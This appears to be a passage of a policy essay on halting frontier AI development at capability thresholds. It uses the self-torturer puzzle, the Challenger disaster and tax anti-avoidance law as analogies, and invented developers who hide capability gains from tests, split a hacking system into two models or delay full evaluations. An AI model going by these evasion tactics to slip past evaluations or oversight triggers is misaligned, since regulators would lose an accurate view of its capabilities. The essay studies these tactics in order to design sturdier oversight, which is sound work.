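The heap shows how people lose track of a boundary. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, added a payment for every step. In Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, doctors attach an electrical device to a person, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. The puzzle then goes as follows:

1. Each week the person may try out all the settings, but must then return to the current one and either stay there or move up by one. Moving back down is impossible.
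2. Each move up earns $10,000.
3. The person cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so a move up always seems worth making.
4. At setting 1,000 the person has $10 million and is in such pain that they would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again.

The person prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers the bottom setting to the top one. These preferences form a loop, so no ranking of the settings from best to worst fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) compares the case to overeating, where one more bite never makes a noticeable difference but very many bites together do.

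Quinn's own answer was to choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it unless new facts come to light. The philosopher Erik Carlson suggested a way to choose that point. The person compares settings far enough apart to tell which is better, say every 50, and plans to stop at the highest one that is better than all the lower ones. If 300 is better than everything lower and 350 is worse than some earlier setting, the person stops at 300.

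Others deny that every step is worth taking. *Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) argued that neighbouring settings do differ. If the person described each setting many times, they might call a given setting "moderately painful" slightly more often than the one below it. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* treats the puzzle as a heap paradox about when the extra money stops being worth the extra pain. In its model, the money is worth 5 units per setting and the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The best place to stop is setting 10, with a net value of about 32.5. Setting 11 has a net value of about 31.7, so the first wrong step loses less than one unit. By setting 16, the person is worse off than at the start. Real preferences would be too vague to identify setting 10 as the best, but stopping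 anywhere near it would be reasonable.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think the self-torturer's mistake lies in the whole pattern of choices and need not lie in any single one. A pain-free life is a vague project, like writing a good book. An author can skip any particular hour of writing but will fail by skipping them all. The project therefore permits the self-torturer to refuse the money at some point, even though taking it would look better at that moment. They also point out that harm may come by chance instead of building up. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer, smoking the next one is never a worse choice than smoking the one before.

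White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a person who never made a plan cannot break one, but has still gone wrong by ending up at setting 1,000. Under White's own rule, the person may move up only if that move could belong to a plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not anyone made it. Judging each setting only against the "shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor" is a mistake.

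A baseline reset is the same mistake. Six releases that each add a 1.8-fold gain together produce a 34-fold increase. White's rule suggests that a judge could ask whether any sensible regulator would have approved that increase at the start without a full assessment. If not, the sixth release should not go ahead without one, however small it is. The rule works only when people could foresee the choices they would face, so it is better suited to dangers that a ladder already names than to ones nobody expected.

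The AI case is harder than Quinn's in two respects. The self-torturer can try setting 1,000 for an afternoon before choosing, but nobody can safely try out a catastrophe. The self-torturer also feels all the pain, whereas an AI developer collects the money while most of the danger falls on other people, so a developer could plan perfectly and still choose to go on, even though good planning would save the self-torturer.

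### Flying with damaged seals

Institutions can go wrong in the same way. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA engineers had known for years that flights were damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to hold the gas in. The publisher's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, attributes the accident to a disastrous mistake and rejects the usual explanation of misconduct.

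Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that departures from a safety standard gradually become accepted. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that engineers investigated the first damage and thought they understood it. The next launch went well, but the damage came back a few launches later. Each time, a second O-ring held, so NASA waived its requirements and kept flying. Engineers also sealed the joints with heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle's safe returns seemed to confirm that the repairs worked.

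In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three kinds of signal that misled NASA. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without. Others were weak, because they came from conditions so unusual that nobody expected them again. The rest were routine, because damage occurred so often that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay its schedule to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

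The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%. A run of harmless AI releases is similarly weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, and weaker still if each model is more capable than the last.

In one way NASA's case is worse than a developer's, because its managers kept widening the limit itself, which is closer to rewording a rung or resetting an alert threshold than to staying at 79%. But Vaughan also explains why outside checks failed. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams for information, and the safety staff relied on the agency for their budget. An investigating commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff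 at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2003, seventeen years after *Challenger*, the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after a similar history, this time of foam striking the craft during launch, and people at NASA believed they had followed all the rules.

### Two developers at 79%

If honest people can drift like this, a judge cannot infer evasion from a row of scores below the line. Consider two invented developers, Alder and Birch, which have each released four models scoring 71%, 76%, 79% and 79%. An investigator with access to both companies applies four tests:

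| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Did it bear a cost only to stay below? | It ended its last training run 19 days early, with scores still rising, and paid for the unused computing time | It finished its last run as planned, after scores had levelled off |
| Did it jump once the judge relaxed the limit? | It reached 84% three weeks after the halt moved to 85% | It reached 81% after eight months |
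| What do internal documents show? | A manager told staff to keep the score under 80% | Engineers complained that the model had stopped improving |
| Did it make design choices with no other purpose? | It split its hacking system into two models that are useful only together | It sells a large model, and a small one for phones |

Alder obviously had the line in mind, but not all the evidence points to evasion. By ending the run early, it accepted a weaker model, which is what the line is meant to achieve. The jump afterwards is also consistent with restraint, since any developer that really holds back will build up an overhang. Only the split system let Alder keep the dangerous ability while hiding it from the test.

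Each test also gives some wrong results. Suppose that one developer in five is evading, that 70% of evaders jump when a limit moves, and that 20% of the others do. Seeing a jump then raises the probability that a developer is evading from 20% to about 47%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 75%. A jump appears only after the limit has moved, so it cannot help a judge who must decide now.

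Internal documents are the best evidence of purpose until staff learn that investigators read them and start discussing their aims in person instead. Design choices, such as those behind Nvidia's A800, are harder to hide, but a company can usually give a second reason for them. Alder could say that two smaller models are cheaper to run, and the investigator would have to check whether customers save money.

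### Whether intent should matter

Suppose Birch's customers connect its two models, which nobody at Birch expected, and the pair solves 88% of the exercises, the same as Alder's pair. If a halt required proof of intent, the judge could stop Alder but not Birch, even though their systems are equally dangerous. A third developer might announce that it was stopping at 79% because it feared what came next. It would be staying below the line on purpose, and a rule against that would penalise the most cautious of the three companies.

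A halt should therefore depend on what a system can do, measured as well as the judge can manage, and the judge should be able to order one without accusing anybody. This makes halts faster, since investigators may need months to establish what a company's managers were thinking. It also makes them easier for a company to accept, because stopping does not mean admitting guilt.

The best argument for considering intent is that a developer that has evaded one test will probably look for a way around the next. That justifies watching it more closely, and intent can properly affect fines, the frequency of inspections and how far a judge trusts the developer's own figures. Anti-avoidance clauses also depend on purpose, since they let a judge disregard an arrangement made mainly to stay below a threshold. Under such a system, Alder and Birch would both halt at 88%. When they applied to restart,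 the judge might accept some of Birch's own test results but would send outside testers to Alder.

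## Rules against the tactics, tested on one developer's path

A judge who halts developers for what their systems can do, whatever their motives, still needs a rule that detects those capabilities in time. Cedar, a third invented developer, starts with models at a true capability level of 80, on a scale where danger begins at 100. Every two months it releases a model 4 points more capable than the last. The judge sees only a test score, which reflects each gain in full until the score is within 4 points of the rung. Cedar then turns to improvements that the test mostly misses, so the score rises by only a quarter of each later gain.

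| Release | Month | True level | Score with the rung at 100 | Score with the rung at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 4 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 3 | 6 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 4 | 8 | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| 6 | 12 | 104 | 98 | 95 |
| 7 | 14 | 108 | 99 | |
| 8 | 16 | 112 | 100 | |

Four judges apply different rules to this path. One halts Cedar at a score of 100. Another halts it at 95 and tells Cedar this in advance. A third uses a cumulative trigger that counts training effort and, after every third release, forces a full test that finds the true level. The fourth halts Cedar if its score rises 15 points within a year.

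| Rule | Cedar halts at release | True level at the halt | The same, if the score recorded every gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at a score of 100 | 8 | 112 | 100 |
| Halt at a score of 95 | 6 | 104 | 96 |
| Full test every third release; halt if it finds 100 or more | 6 | 104 | 104 |
| Halt if the score rises 15 points in a year | 4 | 96 | 96 |

Hiding gains lets Cedar develop for six more months and gain 12 more points before the rung at 100 triggers. Hiding gains doesn't affect the full test, but that test happens only every six months, so even an honest developer passes 100 before the judge tests it. Only the rate trigger stops Cedar before it reaches the danger level, partly because Cedar has not yet begun to hide its gains at release 4.

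### A lower rung and the same crowd

Moving the rung from 100 to 95 creates a 5-point buffer below the danger level and stops Cedar 8 points lower. But Cedar responds by hiding its gains earlier and still ends up past 100.

Suppose the score records everything until it is w points below the rung, and a share s of each gain after that. It then takes w/s points of real progress to move the score the last w points, so at the halt the true level is

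rung − w + w/s.

For Cedar, w is 4 and s is a quarter, so it halts at a true level about 12 points above the rung, wherever the judge places the rung. With the rung at 95, Cedar halts at 104 instead of 107 because it jumps from 88 to 92 in one release and starts hiding its gains a point late. By this formula, the judge would need a rung at 88 to stop Cedar at 100. If Cedar learned to hide nine-tenths of its gains, the rung would have to drop to 64. If it could hide all of them, no buffer would be enough.

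With a buffer of that size, which puts the rung at 88, an honest developer has to halt six months before its models would have become dangerous. It still has a reason to stop at 87, so models cluster just below 88 as they would have just below 100. The buffer makes that cluster safer, but it doesn't reduce the sudden loss a developer takes on reaching the rung, which causes the clustering.

A judge could keep the lower rung secret. If Cedar believed the line was at 100, its score would reach 96 at release 4 and trip the hidden rung at 95. This would work only once, because the halt would reveal where the rung was.

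A fixed buffer also gives less time as progress speeds up. Cedar gains 2 points a month, so a 5-point buffer lasts two and a half months. At double the pace, it would last about five weeks. Cotra warns that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### What companies use as buffers now

Company frameworks mostly rely on early-warning levels instead of measured margins. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which it can reset. OpenAI's framework now has only one level, High, below Critical. The first version also had Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the change, gives the case for dropping them, which is that every new model was at least Low and everyone accepted the release of Medium ones. The review still calls the loss regrettable, because outsiders could use the lower levels to place a model on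 a scale long before it became dangerous. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In its December 2025 survey, METR quotes Microsoft's framework, which grades each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. Meta's framework uses moderate, high and critical, and the company says it will stop development at the critical level if it cannot reduce the risk.

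Anthropic replaced its numerical safety margin with a verbal one, and the table of thresholds in its current policy has neither. When it dropped its sixfold margin in 2024, Anthropic noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Under its May 2025 policy, it could release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the current table, Anthropic says only that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with milder duties, "may be sensible", a phrase it uses for AI research.

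These choices are understandable, since a buffer is the distance between two points and companies seldom specify the second. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

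### Between two full tests

Cedar would find a scheduled full test harder to game than a score, so it would try to postpone the test. The judge counts training effort. If better algorithms let Cedar make the same gain with a quarter less effort, the count reaches the limit after four releases instead of three. Cedar is then tested at release 4, where it passes at 96, and at release 8, where it fails at 112, so it has done no better against the fixed rung.

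Requiring a test every six months closes this gap, because the test falls due however little effort Cedar spends. The judge also has to account for growth between tests. At release 3 the full test finds 92, below the danger level of 100, but Cedar will gain another 12 points before the next scheduled test. A judge who compares only the 92 with the danger level lets Cedar continue, while one who adds the expected growth gets 104 and either halts Cedar or tests it again sooner.

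### Speed as the trigger

A rate trigger fires based on how fast capability is growing, not on the level it has reached. It is useful when nobody knows where danger begins, because unusually fast growth is a warning at any level. It also gives a judge a reason to act before the buffer is used up.

If Cedar knew about the limit of 15 points a year, it could hide half of its gains from the start. Its score would then rise 12 points a year without tripping the trigger, while its true level passed 100 at release 5. Cedar could also stay under the limit without hiding anything, by growing 14 points a year. It would then reach 100 after about seventeen months instead of ten, again without a halt. The delay might be valuable, but a rate trigger alone does not stop a developer willing to grow slowly enough.

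Rates are also harder to measure than levels because they depend on two scores, each with its own error. On a test with a standard error of 4 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5.7. A developer that truly gained 10 points in a year would appear to have gained 15 or more about 19% of the time.

The trigger would most hurt honest developers that start far behind. Suppose a newcomer starts at 40 and gains 16 points in eight months by copying published methods. It trips the same trigger as Cedar, although it is still 44 points below the danger level. One remedy is to estimate the time left by dividing the remaining distance by the speed. Cedar, at 88 and gaining 24 points a year, has six months left, while the newcomer, at 56, has twenty-two. A judge who ordered a full test when fewer than six months remained would leave the newcomer alone. But the judge would again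 need to estimate where danger begins, and Cedar could still appear to have more time by hiding gains.

Anthropic's rate trigger protects fast developers in another way, because a doubling that comes only from more staff or chips does not meet it. But the judge then has to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. Excluding chips also leaves a gap, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if extra chips produced it.

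OpenAI's framework also contains a rate trigger. A model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (the framework's example is four weeks) and the pace lasts for several months. If "several" means three months, the company would be about three generations further on when the trigger fired.

The response matters as much as the trigger. When Anthropic declared its threshold met in November, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner. A judge would want to settle those implications beforehand.

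A waiting period limits speed without measuring capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. As a first step, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training it. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Michael Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

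If Cedar could not start on a new model until the wait for the last one had ended, a wait of 14 days per release would delay it from reaching 100 by ten weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by ten to fifteen months. The real delay would be shorter, since Cedar could keep using its older models during each wait. It could also describe a new model as a minor update that does not advance the frontier.

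Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from the danger, in which case the waits add up to 84 days. That is plainly too short for a halt, but it has some value as a test of whether a company can keep to a speed limit, because an auditor can check a date far more easily than a growth rate.

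### Looking through the arrangement

Tax authorities have dealt for most of a century with people who obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares she wanted to sell. If the company had paid them out to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it and sold the shares, claiming the lower tax rate for capital gains. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the statute on company reorganisations step by step. It ruled against her anyway, because the second company had no business purpose and the statute was not meant to cover such a device.

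Many countries have since written this idea into law as a general anti-avoidance or anti-abuse rule. The European Union's 2016 directive on tax avoidance tells member states to ignore arrangements that are not genuine and whose main aims include a tax advantage contrary to the law's purpose. It expressly includes a series of arrangements, so a company can't escape by splitting one scheme into steps. Britain's rule, from 2013, applies only to abusive schemes, defined as those that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority has to prove the abuse and must first ask an independent panel for an opinion, which the courts then take into account. In 2017 the panel's first published opinion went against a scheme that paid company directors in gold bullion.

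An anti-avoidance clause would likewise let a halt judge disregard an arrangement and treat the developer as if it had taken the ordinary route. The judge could then test the two models in Alder's split hacking system as one. The clause would help less against a developer that moves its gains out of the metric, because the judge would still have to find a wider test that measures them. It wouldn't, and shouldn't, apply to a developer that really stopped short of the trigger.

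Delay is a greater problem for a halt judge than for a tax authority. A tax authority that wins after five years can still collect the money with interest, but a halt judge cannot take back what Cedar learned in the meantime. If the judge could disregard Cedar's hidden gains at once, the rung at 100 would stop it at release 5. If proving Cedar's purpose took six months, the halt would come at release 8, with the true level at 112, the same as under the fixed rung without a clause.

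### Rules, standards and careful developers

An anti-avoidance clause is deliberately vague. Lawyers would call it a standard, like a ban on driving at an excessive speed, as opposed to a rule, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when officials work out what the law requires, which is before anyone acts for a rule and afterwards for a standard. Rules therefore take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to follow and enforce, because drivers and courts must work out the content each time. Rules are worth writing for conduct that happens often and in similar forms. For rare and varied conduct, writing detailed rules in advance wastes effort on cases that never arise.

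On that reasoning, standards suit frontier AI fairly well, since there are few developers and each finds its own way around a metric. But each training run is a very large investment, and a developer needs to know beforehand whether it will be allowed to use the resulting model.

Critics object that vague law deters conduct it does not forbid. Richard Craswell and John Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that it can also fail to deter conduct it does forbid. Suppose a developer would go to 108 without a rule, gains 1 for each point, and loses 15 if an adjudicator decides that it went too far. The adjudicator's line is somewhere around 100.

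| Standard deviation of the adjudicator's line | The developer stops at |
|---|---|
| 0 (a known line) | 100 |
| 2 points | 97 |
| 5 points | 108 |

When the line is slightly uncertain, the developer gives up 3 points of lawful capability because each one would noticeably raise the risk of a penalty. When the line is very uncertain, even stopping at 97 leaves a 27% chance of the penalty, so holding back reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and the developer doesn't do it. A heavier penalty restores the caution. With a penalty of 60, which a long halt might impose, the developer would stop at about 91 even with the wider uncertainty.

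People who fear a catastrophe might welcome that result, because the developer has added its own buffer and has no published number to stay just below. Schelling's uncertain response works in a similar way. But this depends on the developer believing in the penalty, and a halt that few people expect would push the developer towards 108 instead. A developer that stops at 91 also gives up 9 points that the law did not forbid.

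Vague laws also allow arbitrary enforcement. California once required people who wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when the police asked. Officers stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in less than two years under that requirement. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1983, in *Kolender v. Lawson*, because it let the police decide what counted as reliable. An official who could call any model an evasion might pursue a developer that had annoyed the government and ignore the others.

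The best reply to both objections is to limit what the vague clause can do. If it can only order a full test, and the test costs the developer 1 instead of 15, the developer in the example goes to 108 whatever the uncertainty, and the judge gets the measurement. Lawful work then continues, and an official with a grudge can inconvenience a company but not close it. The halt itself would depend on a published number. The British safeguards of an independent panel and a burden of proof on the authority would also help. A developer could also ask for a ruling before it trains a model, which would narrow the uncertainty for everyone who read it.

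Existing frameworks are already vague in ways that favour the companies. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but they note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises less also has fewer commitments to break. If an outside panel interpreted the standard, it could at least rule against the company.

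### The rules together, and what they cost

Each of these rules covers a gap in another, so a judge could combine them:

- Cedar faces a full test after three releases' worth of training effort, and at least every six months.
- A rise of 15 recorded points within a year brings the next full test forward.
- The judge can order a full test if an arrangement seems designed mainly to keep the score down.
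- Once a full test finds 88 or more, every release gets one.
- A full test that finds 95 or more means a halt.

Under these rules, the full test measures 92 at release 3 and 96 at release 4, so Cedar halts 4 points below the danger level. Hiding gains from the score no longer helps, and neither does keeping training effort low, because the six-month test is due anyway. The rules still depend on the quality of the full test. If it misses 6 points, perhaps because the testers lack tools that customers will later build, it measures 94 at release 5, and Cedar halts only at release 6, when its true level is 104. Using several tests that fail for different reasons would reduce that risk.

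Full tests also have random errors, and a buffer makes those errors more likely to stop a safe developer. Suppose another developer's models have levelled off at 90 and will never be dangerous. The developer takes six full tests a year, and any result at or above the halt line stops it by mistake. The table compares the chance of a mistaken halt with the chance that Cedar passes its tests at releases 3, 4 and 5, and so continues beyond 100. The calculations assume that the errors are independent.

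| Halt line | Standard error of the test | Safe developer halted within a year | Cedar continues beyond 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 41% |
| 97 | 4 | 22% | 12% |
| 95 | 4 | 49% | 3% |
| 95 | 2 | 4% | 0.2% |

With the less accurate test, the judge has to choose between letting Cedar through and halting safe developers about half the time. Companies would not tolerate that many false halts for long. GovAI, writing about Anthropic's retreat from its earlier promises, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow. Quadrupling the test items halves the standard error and reduces both kinds of mistake. Shrinking the buffer without improving the test reduces one kind but increases the other.

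The staffing looks manageable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews. Six assessments of that size would occupy three or four people for a year, and covering a dozen developers near a trigger would take around forty. Using four times as many test items would add work, though many of them can run automatically.

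Time is the tighter limit. Cedar releases a model every two months, so a team that started from scratch each time and took eleven weeks would report on one model after the next had come out. The assessors would already have to be inside the company, with access to its records and tools. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If they were to run a halt ladder, the judge would have to choose and pay them, because a developer that can dismiss its assessors controls when the next full test happens.
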